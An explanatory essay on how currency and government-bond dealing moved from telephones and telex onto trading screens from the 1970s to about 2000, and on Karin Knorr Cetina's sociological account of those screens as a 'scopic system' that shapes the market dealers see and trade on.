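# How currency and bond dealers see the market through their screens

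## What do currency and bond dealers do, and how did their market move onto screens?

Currency and bond dealers work at banks, where they buy and sell national currencies and government debt, partly to serve customers and partly for the bank's own account. Until the early 1970s they found one another by telephone and by telex, a network of teleprinters that firms used to exchange typed messages. Over the next three decades most of their market moved onto computer screens, where they follow prices, read news and strike deals with people they may never meet. A currency market has no hall where dealers can go to watch it, so what they know of it depends heavily on what their screens show. Sociologists became interested in banks' trading rooms in the 1990s.

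### What a dealer does

A dealer (or market maker) quotes two prices for a currency or bond, one to buy at and one to sell at. In the market as a whole, the bid is the highest price at which someone offers to buy, the ask is the lowest at which someone offers to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. A dealer who could always buy at the bid and sell at the ask would earn the spread each time. In practice the price moves between the two trades, so the dealer also gains or loses on his position, which is whatever he currently holds or owes in a currency or bond. Someone who holds dollars is "long" dollars and gains if they rise, while someone who has sold dollars he does not yet own is "short" and gains if they fall.

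Companies, pension funds and other customers come to dealers because they need foreign money to pay for goods, to invest, or to protect themselves against a change in rates. But Mizrach and Neely (2006) point out in *The Transition to Electronic Communications Networks in the Secondary Treasury Market* that most currency trading is between dealers, because each of them is trying to manage a position. Inter-dealer brokers match buyers with sellers and take no positions of their own. All this trading happens over the counter, which means directly between institutions rather than on a central exchange. The simplest deal is the spot trade, an exchange of two currencies at the current price, with payment usually two working days later.

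A government bond is a loan to a state that the lender can sell on. The state pays fixed interest and returns the principal on a set date. Because these payments are fixed, a buyer's return, or yield, rises when the bond's price falls. Dealers trade bonds over the counter too. A bond future is a standard contract, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell government bonds on a later date at a price agreed today. The two markets are closely linked. Mizrach and Neely found that US government bonds and their futures contributed almost equally to setting prices from 1995 to 1999, and that the futures dominated afterwards.

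### Fifteen million dollars in November 1996

*Global Microstructures* (2002), by the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina and the former trader Urs Bruegger, reproduces the typed records of several currency trades at a large Zurich bank. Bruegger did 12 months of fieldwork on the bank's trading floor in 1996. The bank ranked among the ten most profitable in the world at currency trading, so the records come from the top end of the market.

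At 9:23 Greenwich time on 25 November 1996, a London dealer asked a dealer in Zurich for a price in 10 million dollars against Swiss francs. He did not say whether he wanted to buy or sell. By convention, callers don't reveal this, so that the other side has a reason to quote fairly. The Zurich dealer typed 6267, meaning that he would buy dollars at 1.4062 francs and sell them at 1.4067. The London dealer typed 67 to buy the dollars at the higher price. Routine trades like this take 20 seconds or less.

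The last of those decimal places is the pip, the usual smallest step in a currency quote, which is 0.0001 for most pairs. The spread here was five pips. If the Zurich dealer bought the 10 million dollars back at 1.4062, he would earn 10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 francs.

At 13:01 the same day a dealer at the London office of a large American investment bank sold the Zurich dealer 15 million dollars. This trade broke the usual form. The caller said openly that he wanted to sell, and the Zurich dealer answered with a single price, 83. Neither of them typed the leading digits, because both already knew them. If these were 1.40, as in the morning's trade, the price was 1.4083 and the 15 million dollars cost 21,124,500 francs. The value of a pip does not depend on that guess:

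15,000,000 dollars × 0.0001 francs per dollar = 1,500 francs.

The Zurich dealer was now long 15 million dollars, and each further pip made or lost him 1,500 francs until he sold them. He had bought them even though he had just told the caller that the dollar was heading lower. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger think he did so because the two men had a long-standing relationship and because he valued knowing which way an important bank was moving. After the trade, he in turn told the caller that his floor was buying around 150 million German marks against francs and that he thought the rate had little further to rise.

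A third record from that day shows how a delay of a few seconds can cost money. At 11:35 a dealer in Milan asked a dealer in Zurich for a price on 5 million dollars, got a quote of 63 to 64, and then kept him waiting while a customer decided. A dealer who has quoted must honour the price for about two seconds, and until the caller answers he carries the risk that the market moves. The Zurich dealer typed an angry reminder that this was the spot market. The Milan dealer apologised, released him from the quote and, when ready, asked again. The new quote was 62 to 63, so the Milan dealer sold at 62 instead of 63. On 5 million dollars, the delay cost his side 500 francs.

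### Telephone, telex and big sheets

None of those three conversations could have happened in that form twenty years earlier. Alan Baker, a former London bullion dealer, recalls in *Reuters Stockmaster*, a short piece from the London Bullion Market Association, that dealers in the 1960s had no live price to look at. They followed news on ticker tape and rang their competitors to check prices. Around 1968 Baker's dealing room got its first price machine, a Reuters Stockmaster, which the whole room shared. A dealer typed a code and waited for three red digits to light up. The machine showed no decimal point, so he had to know already which three figures of the price he was looking at.

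Currency dealers had little need for speed while governments held exchange rates fixed, as they had since 1944 under the Bretton Woods agreement. The agreement began to collapse in 1971, when President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold. Once rates moved freely, banks could trade currencies to profit from the movements as well as to settle customers' bills. Average daily turnover in the main currency instruments rose from $36.4 billion in 1974 to $1.5 trillion in April 1998, according to the central bank statistics that Knorr Cetina and Bruegger cite.

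In *How are Global Markets Global?*, Knorr Cetina describes the trading rooms of the early 1970s, based on interviews with people who had worked in them. The rooms had desks, phone lines and a calculating machine, and sometimes a phone booth in the middle for international calls, which staff still had to order through the telephone company. A ticker printed about 50 metres of headlines and price pointers a day. A former chief of trading described fetching the opening rates from all over Europe every morning. His traders converted them into francs and wrote them on "big sheets", which the bank displayed on wall boards. The first screens in these rooms only showed pictures of the handwritten sheets.

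A bank would work out its dollar price and send it by telex or read it over the phone, but the price had often changed by the time the answer arrived, as The Baron's *Richard Nixon's role in creating Thomson Reuters* (2008) explains. (The Baron is a website of former Reuters staff.) Each call gave only one bank's price. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger write that dealers spent most of their working day finding out who was willing to deal and at what price.

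### Monitor and on-screen dealing

Reuters, then a news agency with little money, started its Monitor service in London on 25 June 1973. Banks typed their own currency rates into the system, other banks and companies read them, and Reuters charged both groups. At first several banks saw no point in paying to hand over their own information, and brokers feared losing business. Reuters planned to launch with 15 firms that would both contribute and read rates and 15 that would only read them, but only five were contributing when the service began, according to The Baron's *Reuters technical development chronology 1970-1974*. The service caught on in 1974, when Reuters signed 109 contracts between March and June.

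Trevor Bartlett, who worked on the software, describes in The Baron's *Reuter Monitor* what users saw on their screens. Each contributor owned one or more pages of 12 rows by 64 characters, and each page had a four-letter code (BAXX held Barclays' exchange rates). When a bank changed a figure, the new figure lit up on every terminal worldwide that was showing the page. Some pages showed several banks' rates side by side, letting readers compare them at a glance. A bank could also bar named competitors from seeing its pages, so two dealers might have access to different pages.

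The prices on Monitor were indicative, meaning that they signalled interest but nobody had to trade at them. They also changed only when someone typed in new ones. Bartlett recalls that clients were wary of spending time on updates, and that Reuters sales staff had to coax them. One fix was a device that sent Monitor a copy of whatever a dealer typed into the bank's own system.

Accounts differ on when Monitor began to carry news as well as prices. Knorr Cetina writes that it did so from the beginning, but Bartlett and the economic historian Gerben Bakker, in *The Terminal Revolution* (2025), date the change to 1975. The Baron's *Reuters technical development chronology 1975-1979* gives the same year and also mentions a flashing message for urgent items. The later date looks right, so for about two years dealers could see on Monitor that a rate had moved but had to look elsewhere for the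 reason. The delay did not hold the service back for long, since subscriptions grew from about 500 in 1975 to more than 5,000 in 1979, by Bakker's figures.

Dealers still had to trade by phone or telex until 1981, when Reuters added a dealing service that let two dealers type to each other and agree a trade on the same screen. Knorr Cetina, drawing on a history of the company, counts 145 subscribing institutions in nine countries at the start, while The Baron's *Reuters technical development chronology 1980-1984* gives 120 subscribers. Dealers could now close a deal in two to four seconds, and within a year the service had reached Hong Kong, Singapore and the Middle East.

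Mizrach and Neely give a different account, in which the 1981 system carried information but did not allow trading, and trading moved from the telephone to the screen only with its successor in 1989. They call the system the "Reuters Market Data Service". The former Reuters staff call it the Reuters Monitor Dealing Service, and they, Bakker and Knorr Cetina all agree that people dealt on it. The two economists probably mistook what the abbreviation RMDS stood for. The 1981 system did not match buyers with sellers automatically, so the two dealers had to reach agreement themselves, in words.

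Dealers developed a shorthand that Euromoney's *Thank FX for the internet* compares to text messaging: "mine" to buy, "urs" to sell, "ntg" for nothing doing. The 1989 version, Dealing 2000-1, let a dealer hold four conversations at once, up from two in the old version, and the network came to around 22,000 terminals, as the South China Morning Post's *Reuters dealing service wins approval of money brokers* reported. Unlike Monitor, on-screen dealing gave dealers a live view of who was calling and for how much, but only the two banks in a conversation could see it.

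### Why prices in different cities drew together

Suppose a bank in Zurich is selling dollars at 1.4067 francs while a bank in London is buying them at 1.4077. Anyone who knows both prices can buy in Zurich, sell in London and make ten pips, or 10,000 francs on 10 million dollars. This is arbitrage, and it tends to close the gap, since buying pushes the Zurich price up and selling pushes the London price down.

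In the telephone market such gaps could last because few people knew about them. A dealer had to call both cities, perhaps waiting for an operator to find an overseas line, and the first price might have gone by the time he heard the second. Monitor displayed rates from many banks to every subscriber. The rates were only indicative, but they showed dealers where it was worth asking for a firm price, and many dealers saw the same gap at once. Knorr Cetina concludes that arbitrage between places lost much of its importance as a result.

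I would not attribute the whole change to screens. Someone who had traded through the 1970s might object to that explanation, with some justification.

Trading volume also grew enormously in those years, and a busier market would have narrowed the gaps anyway. Knorr Cetina relies here on dealers' recollections and company history, and measurements of price gaps before and after 1973 would be stronger evidence. Still, the mechanism is simple, and a ten-pip gap seems unlikely to have lasted long when several thousand subscribers could see it.

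### Electronic brokers

By the late 1980s a dealer could see roughly what the market price was and could deal on screen with one bank at a time. But he could not see the best price at which someone would definitely trade at that moment. For that he relied on human brokers, whose voices came into the room over an intercom.

In 1992 Reuters launched Dealing 2000-2, a system that took over this job. Two rivals, Minex and the Electronic Broking Service (EBS), followed in 1993. A group of large banks set up EBS, which bought out Minex in 1996. An electronic broker ranks dealers' orders, shows the best prices without names and matches trades. Dealers adopted these systems slowly at first, but by 2001 electronic platforms carried over 60 percent of trading between dealers, according to an estimate that Mizrach and Neely cite. Human brokers and telephones remained in use for customers and for less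 heavily traded currencies.

### Bonds

The bond market took a different route onto screens from the currency market, and bond dealing moved there more slowly. A dealer in US government debt faces a long list of securities, rather than the single price that a dealer in dollars against francs watches. Mizrach and Neely count 99 notes and 43 bonds in February 2006, most of which rarely traded. The latest issues of each maturity, which dealers call "on-the-run", together account for about 70 percent of all trading.

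Screens with bond prices nevertheless came early. In 1972 Cantor Fitzgerald, an inter-dealer broker in New York, bought control of Telerate, which distributed prices over a computer network, and began to post bond prices on the network. Subscribers paid for the data and then took their business to the broker who supplied it. Monitor added bonds in 1975 and US government securities in 1978.

Most of the other brokers gave access to their screens only to primary dealers, the firms that deal directly with the Federal Reserve, and to firms hoping to become primary dealers. *Government Securities* (1987) is the transcript of a hearing on the subject that the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, held in February 1987. Trading on the screens was "blind", meaning that nobody saw whose bid or offer it was. The primary dealers defended this anonymity by arguing that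 rivals would otherwise work out their positions and trade accordingly.

Thomas Mullarkey, a partner at the excluded firm Lazard Frères, told the panel that his side was losing money to competitors with better price information. Lazard often had to trade through a primary dealer, which revealed its intentions to a rival. Cantor did serve outsiders, and its prices reached the public through Telerate, but Mullarkey objected that Cantor handled only a small part of the market and that primary dealers used it as a last resort. He was arguing his own firm's case, but the brokers' association agreed that wider access would probably deepen the market and narrow spreads. It worried, though, that the primary dealers might leave.

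So two bond dealers in the same city could see quite different markets on their screens. In 1990 GAO recommended that Congress give the Treasury power to ensure public access to the brokers' information. The following year, under pressure from regulators and dealers, five brokers set up GovPX to publish their prices and volumes as trades took place, but Cantor did not join.

Michael Bloomberg and three former colleagues from the bank Salomon Brothers founded Bloomberg in 1981. Investors can tell little from a bond's price until they convert it into a yield and compare that with the yields of other bonds. The Bloomberg terminal did these calculations instantly. It also drew the yield curve, a graph of yields against the time left until repayment, and let users run through different scenarios. Telerate's terminals could not do this, and most competitors kept too little historical data to try.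 Bakker argues that the terminal made investors less dependent on the dealers who were selling to them. By 1991, ten thousand Bloomberg terminals were in use.

Actual trading of government bonds on screen came last. Cantor opened its electronic platform, eSpeed, in March 1999, and a group of Wall Street firms responded with BrokerTec, which began operating commercially in 2000. By 2005 the two platforms handled nearly all trading in on-the-run Treasuries, with about 61 percent on BrokerTec and 39 percent on eSpeed.

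Mizrach and Neely compared trades that human brokers reported through GovPX in 1999 with trades on eSpeed in 2004. The estimated spread fell from 0.83 to 0.21 hundredths of a percent for the two-year note, a drop of 75 percent, and by 78 percent for the 30-year bond. Brokers' fees dropped from $39 per million dollars of bonds in the voice market to $2.50 or less for the best customers. Trading in Treasuries grew a great deal between those years, so some of the narrowing may come from the busier market, although cheap electronic trading probably helped make it busier. Older bonds stayed largely with human brokers because buyers and sellers still had to negotiate quantities and settlement details.

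### A currency dealer's desk around 2000

By the end of the 1990s, a currency dealer at a large bank had up to five screens. Knorr Cetina's observations in Zurich, New York and Sydney provide a fairly complete list of them.

| Display | What the dealer saw | Could he trade on it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic broker (EBS) | The best bids and offers for a currency pair, without names | Yes, at the price shown |
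| Reuters conversational dealing | Typed price requests and replies, with the other bank's identity | Yes, with that bank |
| Indicative prices | Rates posted by banks around the world | No |
| Position and profit | What he was long or short, his recent deals, his running profit or loss | No |
| News | Headlines, economic commentary, analysts' interpretations | No |
| Internal bulletin board | Reports from colleagues in the bank's other offices | No |

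The electronic broker mattered most. Traders estimated that roughly 80 percent or more of their deals went through it, and they also checked its prices when deciding what to quote to a caller on the Reuters system. The position display mattered to traders personally because the bank credited each spot trader with his own profit or loss at the end of every day, and his yearly bonus could be several times his salary.

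The bulletin board, which banks introduced from 1996–97, was the newest of the six. On one board that Knorr Cetina and Bruegger quote, dealers in Tokyo pass on a rumour at 2:24 a.m. that the Bank of France is in the market. About an hour later, dealers in Singapore report that they bought 50 million dollars against francs at 1.3895 for a German bank. A Zurich dealer who sat down at seven could read both entries before making his first price, including the Singapore trade, which no outside news service would have given him.

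Dealers still followed some of the market by ear, through telephones, the voice broker on the intercom, and colleagues shouting across the room. They sat close together but faced their screens, so they listened to one another more than they looked at one another. They ate lunch at their desks and asked a neighbour to keep watch when they stepped out. Some who left the job bought a small handheld Reuters screen to keep following prices.

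## What does it mean to call the screens a scopic system?

Knorr Cetina argues that by about 2000 the screens on a currency dealer's desk had become the place where the market happened. She calls them a scopic system, meaning hardware, software and human feeds that together collect, augment and project a reality to which people respond. "Scopic" comes from the Greek for seeing, as in "periscope".

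She compares such a system to an array of crystals that act as lenses and focus scattered light on one point. A more everyday example she gives is someone who watches an event and televises a picture of it to an audience, which reacts to the picture because it cannot see the event. On a trading floor, the people in the picture are also the audience, so when a dealer acts on what he sees, the picture changes for everyone, including him.

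Knorr Cetina told Alex Preda, a sociologist of finance and her former student, in an interview that the scopic system is probably her most important concept (Preda and Knorr Cetina, *Karin Knorr Cetina*, 2022).

### One trade around the loop

Suppose a dealer in Zurich wants to sell 5 million dollars. The best bid on the electronic broker is 1.4062 francs per dollar, for up to 5 million dollars, and the next bid down is 1.4061.

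1. Dealers in many cities have typed in the prices at which they will trade. Meanwhile banks post indicative rates, journalists file news, and colleagues write on the bulletin board.
2. Software sorts the orders so that the best bid and the best ask come out on top. It also adds things that no single dealer supplied, such as a history of recent prices.
3. The result appears on trading floors around the world at practically the same moment.
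4. The Zurich dealer sells his 5 million at 1.4062, on the same screen that showed him the price.
5. His trade uses up the bid, so the screens now show 1.4061. A London dealer who was about to quote a price to a caller sees this and quotes a pip lower.

Dealers can change the market through the screen that displays it. A weather service also collects reports, works out a forecast and shows everybody the same map, but its users can't change the weather through that map.

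Knorr Cetina describes the screens as identical on all trading floors. This seems broadly right for the electronic broker, the indicative prices and the news services. Dealers told Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, in *The Market as an Object of Attachment* (2000), that a dealer could fly to Tokyo and carry on trading there the next day. But the position display and the bulletin board were private to one bank, and only the two banks in a typed conversation could read it. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger are more careful in *Global Microstructures*, where they separate the content that all dealers shared from information that merely overlapped, because it had travelled through personal contacts.

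### Reflexive and performative

Knorr Cetina calls the system both "reflexive" and "performative". It is reflexive because dealers see their own collective activity in it and respond to what they see. Their deals move the prices and their remarks appear on bulletin boards, so much of what they watch comes from other dealers. She also means reflex in the sense of a knee jerk, because the result appears almost at once. She uses both senses when she calls the currency market's scopic system a "global reflex system". It is global because it covers all the major time zones.

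The scopic system is performative because dealers do their business on the screen. In the Zurich trade of November 1996, the London dealer made the purchase by typing 67. The philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for utterances that carry out an act, such as a promise. Other sociologists of finance use the word differently, to mean that economists' theories help to create the markets they describe. Knorr Cetina distances herself from that school and told Preda that she is not a performativity theorist.

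A system can have one property without the other. Monitor in the 1970s was reflexive, but nobody could deal on it. Two dealers can deal over the telephone without anyone else seeing it. The screens of the late 1990s had both properties, and according to Knorr Cetina, nearly all dealing had moved onto them, except perhaps when the computers broke down.

A scopic system can coordinate people without a hierarchy. Banks limited how much their dealers could trade and lose but let them form their own views of a currency, and dealers in different banks took no orders from one another. Their actions stayed coordinated because they were all adjusting to much the same display.

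### Pipes and scopes

When Knorr Cetina began this work, economic sociologists mostly explained markets by the relationships among the people in them. In a network market, prices, tips and favours pass along ties between particular people. She calls these ties pipes, a term she takes from the sociologist Joel Podolny. If a London bank quotes a price to a Zurich bank by telephone, only those two banks know it. Her main example of a network market is the trading rooms of the early 1970s.

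Knorr Cetina's *From Pipes to Scopes* (2003) introduced the flow market as a contrast to the network market. A continually updated shared display holds a flow market together. In *The Temporalization of Financial Markets* (2007), Knorr Cetina and Preda describe networks as selective because things reach only the people at the end of a pipe, whereas a scopic system presents them to a large audience at the same time.

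A flow market still has networks. Dealers distinguished between the market as a whole, the contacts they dealt with often, and a smaller circle of friends they talked to almost daily. They used the Reuters conversational system to keep up these friendships, so the networks now ran through the screens too. Knorr Cetina claims that these relationships are no longer the main thing holding the market together.

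She also thinks that the screens broadened what dealers counted as the market. The old trading networks mostly carried prices. When she asked an experienced trader in Zurich whether the market was the price action or the individual participants, he answered, "Everything". His examples included how loudly somebody was screaming, what the central banks and large funds were doing, and what the Malaysian prime minister was saying.

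### How anonymous was the trading?

Her main evidence that relationships had lost their central role is the dealers' estimate that 80 percent or more of trading went through the electronic broker. Two friends might trade with each other there, but their friendship could not influence the deal because neither knew whose price it was. That left at most 20 percent for the conversational system, and some of those trades were also between strangers, since any bank with approved dealing limits could contact any other even if their dealers had never met. One trader told her that the market on screen was "probably like 99.99999% anonymous".

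Nobody seems to have checked the 80 percent figure against the banks' records, and it is hard to reconcile with *The Market as an Object of Attachment*, where Knorr Cetina and Bruegger write that market makers dealt "predominantly" through the conversational system. Electronic brokers were gaining business quickly in those years, so the two descriptions may refer to different times. The estimate for 2001 that Mizrach and Neely cite makes a large shift plausible but does not confirm the exact share.

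The currency market seems to have become a flow market in two stages, and to have completed the second only shortly before Knorr Cetina and Bruegger began to study it. Knorr Cetina writes that from 1981 the market was in only one place, the screen. But until the first electronic broker arrived in 1992, dealers watched shared indicative prices and then traded in on-screen conversations with one bank at a time, which look very much like pipes. Only the electronic brokers completed the loop, by letting a trade immediately alter a firm price that many others could see.

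In 1998 dealers at the largest of the Zurich banks estimated that they were dealing with about 50 institutions, so many of the anonymous prices on their screens must have come from banks they knew well. The broker's rules hid the names, and under different rules the same dealers could have gone on trading by relationship.

Knorr Cetina's position also hardened somewhat. In *Global Microstructures*, Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe the currency market as a large global conversation and present their account as a supplement to the network approach. A year later, in *From Pipes to Scopes*, she writes that the newer, scopic form is replacing networks in some markets. The later wording fits the electronic broker, but the earlier wording fits the trading records better, since dealers in them so often swap information with people they know.

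### A market with no original elsewhere

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger use the word "appresentation" for the way a screen brings something distant or invisible near enough that people can respond to it. They take the word from the philosopher Edmund Husserl and the sociologist Alfred Schutz. Husserl used it for our awareness of the back of a house when we can see only the front. A Zurich dealer cannot see the London dealer who wants 10 million dollars, but the request appears on his screen and he has to answer it.

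So far this could describe any good communication device. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, in *Traders' Engagement with Markets*, go further and deny that the screens, in their core elements, represent "a reality 'out there'". A shop's security camera shows a room that would still exist if the camera failed, but the currency market has no such room behind its screens. An order on the electronic broker is an entry in the system, and the best bid is the highest buy order entered. Dealers trade at the displayed bid, so there is no separate, real bid to check it against.

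They call the screen a "building site" on which people and programs assemble the market. In the past, brokers found the best price by talking to banks, bookkeepers worked out profits and losses, and analysts kept records of past prices. By the late 1990s, software did much of this work in one place. It picked out the best prices worldwide, kept the accounts and produced price histories on request, so the market appeared to dealers as a single thing with a past and a current state.

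The words "in their core elements" matter because the claim is convincing for the firm prices and the deals themselves, but much weaker for the news. When a central bank raises interest rates, it has done so whether or not a headline appears, and a dealer who acts on a false headline can lose money when the truth comes out. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger also report that dealers went back to the telephone during long computer failures, to find prices and reach customers. Presumably they were still trading in the same currency market, although they could see far less of it.

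### A carpet woven as it is rolled out

Information on the screens lasts only briefly. In spot trading, prices change within split seconds even when activity is average. Knorr Cetina compares the display to a carpet rolled out in small sections in front of the dealers. They can step on it and change their position on it, but its threads come together only as the dealers step and unravel again behind them. The threads are the lines of text, which appear and give the dealer something to act on before newer lines replace them.

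The image shows what Knorr Cetina means by "flow", a word that dealers use in another sense. To a dealer, an order is a request to trade once the price reaches a certain level, and it becomes a flow when someone carries it out. Dealers want to hear about large flows because these can move the price. Knorr Cetina uses the word more broadly, to mean that the whole displayed market keeps replacing itself. Knorr Cetina and Preda call this reality "metastable", a term from physics, because it is stable only for as long as a transaction takes and then changes with the transaction.

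Dealers cannot treat the market on their screens as a fixed background, as people can treat a building that is there before they arrive and after they leave. Their own trades help change the market, and a price from ten seconds ago may be useless even though it was correct at the time. Knorr Cetina therefore defines information on the screens by its newness and says that truth, in the sense of matching an independent reality, is not the key to it. This claim is surely too strong for news reports, but it describes prices well.

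The market also moves around the world with the sun, as dealers in Tokyo, Europe and New York trade during their own working days. The market runs on Greenwich Mean Time so that two banks in distant cities put the same date on a trade. New York dealers start at 8 a.m., which is 2 p.m. in Zurich, and trading tends to become hectic while dealers in both cities are at their desks. After New York closes, there is a lull until Tokyo becomes active.

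Knorr Cetina says the market arrives "whole" in each new time zone, though she admits this is somewhat simplified. A Tokyo dealer who turns on his screens in the morning finds the closing rates, volumes and trends of the New York day, along with messages from his contacts there. He has probably also listened to the news at home. On most large floors, analysts then give their assessment at a morning meeting. For contracts that run for months, such as options (rights to buy or sell at a set price in the future), one office may hand the next a "global book", an electronic record of everything it holds.

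The flow therefore takes much human work, as people write the summaries, choose what to mention and answer questions from the next office. The screens carry all this quickly, but a European dealer's picture of the Asian day depends partly on what someone in Tokyo thought worth passing on.

### Who composes the screen world

Reuters, Bloomberg and Telerate supplied most of the equipment and content. In 2001 Reuters had more than 300,000 terminals across all financial markets and Bloomberg more than 150,000, and each earned roughly $2.5 billion from leasing them. These firms began with small tasks, such as collecting and displaying price quotes, and took on more as dealers came to rely on them. Knorr Cetina says the dealers' world has been "outsourced" to corporate specialists.

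The banks contributed indicative rates, bulletin boards and some of the software, including EBS. Dealers supplied the orders and deals, used the bulletin boards to post what they noticed, and gave information to the news and data companies. Dealers therefore helped produce what they saw on their screens, though each contributed only a tiny part of it.

Knorr Cetina writes that she omitted the provider firms' work from her essay for lack of space, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Someone at Reuters or Bloomberg had to decide which headlines to send, and the designers of EBS had to decide to hide the parties' names until a deal was done. Her fieldwork was on trading floors, so it covers how dealers used the finished displays in much more detail than how the companies developed them.

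### The fieldwork behind the theory

Before she turned to finance, Knorr Cetina studied high-energy physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She wanted to understand how an activity could be global, and felt she had not pursued that question far enough at CERN. In the mid-1990s Urs Bruegger, who still worked at a large Zurich bank and wanted to do a doctorate, gave a talk to her colloquium at the University of Bielefeld. He then took her to see the trading floor. She told Preda that she was "immediately hooked".

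*Global Microstructures* describes how Knorr Cetina and Bruegger carried out the study in three Zurich banks. They did most of the work at the largest, where about 40 people traded or sold currencies and currency options. Bruegger spent 12 months there in 1996 as a participant observer, joining in trading-floor activities 60 percent of the time. From May 1997 the two returned together for 12 further periods, totaling 36 full days of observation by the time they published.

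The researchers interviewed two-thirds of the traders and salespeople repeatedly and filled 90 tapes, or about 135 hours. Sixty-two of the tapes recorded traders, 14 heads of trading and sales, eight analysts and six salespeople. The researchers also collected many of the typed dealing records that banks keep automatically, and analysed a random sample of 100 of them.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger used the second bank as a check on the first. It was a smaller player in currency trading and ran day, afternoon and overnight shifts in Zurich to cover different time zones. The researchers taped seven interviews there, did some observation and collected more trading records. They found no differences in the systems dealers used, how they conducted deals or how they faced their screens. The researchers used the third bank, a private bank that managed investments, mainly to learn more about the role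 of knowledge in trading, and they studied only investment management and financial analysis there.

This evidence is a strong basis for describing how dealers at large banks worked. Bruegger had done the job himself, and the typed records show what dealers wrote without relying on their memory. Repeated interviews over several years also let the researchers revisit what they had misunderstood.

The study is a weaker basis for claims about the currency market as a whole. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger acknowledge that the small number of trading floors, all in one city, may limit how far the findings apply. Dealers who had worked elsewhere told them that practices and technology were practically the same everywhere, but the researchers had not yet checked this in person. Knorr Cetina later added observations in New York and Sydney. The 100 records were not a representative sample of all trading,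 because dealers had to agree to hand over each one, so the study cannot show how common each type of conversation was.

The study also began more than twenty years after Monitor. Retired chief traders aged 55 to 85 could describe the earlier market, but nobody had observed it as the study observed the later one. The contrast between a network market in the 1970s and a flow market in the 1990s therefore relies on recollection for the first and direct observation for the second. People who remember chasing prices by telephone may have forgotten any shared picture of the market they had, for example from the news ticker or the voice brokers.

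### The synthetic situation

The sociologist Erving Goffman defined a social situation as a physical area in which two or more people can see and hear one another. This covers a conversation at a bus stop but not a currency trade between Zurich and Milan. In *The Synthetic Situation* (2009), Knorr Cetina proposed extending the definition to synthetic situations, which consist partly or wholly of on-screen projections. The people in them respond to one another and to the screen. They have response presence, which means that each can answer without undue delay even though they are in different places.

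A dealer on the Zurich floor is in an ordinary situation with the colleagues he can hear around him. His screens add a price from the electronic broker, a request from London and a headline from Washington, some of which require an answer. The Zurich dealer who lost patience with Milan in November 1996 was waiting for such an answer. He and the Milan dealer were in a situation together because they shared the same few seconds, much as people who meet in person are because they share a room.

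Knorr Cetina draws on currency trading and other cases to distinguish four types of synthetic situation, and she describes three features of such situations. First, they are informational. People in a room deal with objects and bodies, whereas a dealer has prices and text in front of him and has to work out what they mean for his position.

Secondly, a synthetic situation keeps changing. People who leave a meeting room for five minutes can return to the same table, but a dealer who leaves his desk for that long returns to different prices, perhaps a different story about why they moved, and a position worth more or less than before. This is the constant change that the carpet image describes, and it helps explain why dealers asked a neighbour to watch their screens when they stepped out.

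The third feature is that the situation itself may become a "role-other", something people treat as a party to the interaction, much as they would another person. In the Zurich interviews, the question was how dealers regarded a market made up of other people's trades. Knorr Cetina later turned to software that acts on its own, in a project she leads with Marcus Burkhardt on AI systems as semi-autonomous agents.

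In one of those interviews, a proprietary trader, who speculated for the bank's own account, told Knorr Cetina that the market was a life form with a being of its own. He said it sometimes "all comes together" and at other times is random and directionless. She asked whether he meant the other person in a trade or a third thing. "As a greater being," he replied, and explained that he meant the foreign exchange market as a whole.

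He brought up the life form himself, although her questions encouraged him to develop the idea. The trader who answered "Everything" was looking at the same sort of screens, but he listed people and events without describing a being behind them. Calling the market a single partner or opponent was probably a convenient way to describe the combined effect of many people whose names the screen did not show. A dealer could speak this way without believing that the market was alive, and we can't tell from these two interviews how many dealers believed it.

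## How do dealers anticipate the market from what they see?

A spot dealer must answer a price request almost at once. He has no time to look anything up, so he needs to know the state of the market before the request arrives. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call this a state of "preinformation". Dealers stay in it by watching prices and by reading and swapping news all day, which the two researchers treat as a second kind of work alongside dealing.

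Response presence therefore requires an up-to-date picture of the market as well as being at the keyboard. A dealer who has just returned from an hour away can type the four digits of a quote as fast as anyone else, but he would be basing them on what he knew before he left.

### What a price request gives away

The first lines of a request show the caller's bank, his city and the amount he wants to trade, but not whether he wants to buy or sell. The dealer tries to guess which it is and what the caller will do next. If the caller works for a large hedge fund or an important investment bank, the dealer may take the name as a warning, because that firm's trades could move the price. He then has to quote a buying and a selling price that treat the caller well but also protect his own position. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call the opening line a "challenge", and the bank's record forms listed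 the calling party as the "aggressor".

A dealer can also build his expectations into the quote. If the market stands at 1.4062 to 1.4067 francs per dollar and he expects the dollar to rise, he might quote 1.4064 to 1.4069. A caller who wants to sell dollars gets two pips more from him than from other banks, so the caller will probably sell to him, and the dealer will hold dollars before the rise he expects. On 10 million dollars, the better price costs him 10,000,000 × 0.0002 = 2,000 francs. If he can later sell at 1.4074, he makes 10,000 francs. But a caller who knows the going rate can see that this dealer wants dollars.

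Callers also worry about giving themselves away. Someone with 50 million dollars to sell might ask five banks at the same moment for a price in 10 million each and answer none of them until all five have quoted. If he sold to the fastest bank as soon as it quoted, its dealer would know that someone was selling and might start selling too, which would lower the price for the other four trades. Under dealers' informal code of honor, a dealer should reply promptly, but he may then have to wait while the caller can still trade at his price.

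### Following a movement

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger tentatively suggest that a dealer's reactions at this speed resemble what the philosopher George Herbert Mead called a conversation of gestures, in which one movement sets off the next without much deliberation, as when a fencer parries. They think this depends on the dealer being close enough to the screen for long enough to register every small change in it.

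When asked what shape the market had for him, one trader said that it changed all the time and that the shape was the price action. He then pointed at his screen and described it as a series of places to buy and places to sell. He was following rises and falls he hoped to catch. He didn't estimate what a dollar ought to be worth, and someone who plans to hold dollars for a few minutes doesn't need to.

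Dealers also watch the market differently when they hold a position. Traders told the researchers that they were in the market only once they had taken a position and had no real interest in it before then. In *Traders' Engagement with Markets*, the bank's chief option trader describes noticing when the market becomes insecure or nervous, or when demand is much greater than supply. He calls this a feeling for the market and says that few people have it. Those who do, he says, can anticipate the market and act accordingly, but they find the feeling very hard to recover after time away.

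The trader's feeling about the market sounds like a real skill that needs constant practice, but it could also be partly an illusion, since people remember the hunches that turned out right. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger report what the trader said about his feeling but do not compare it with later prices, so we can't tell from their interviews how often it was right.

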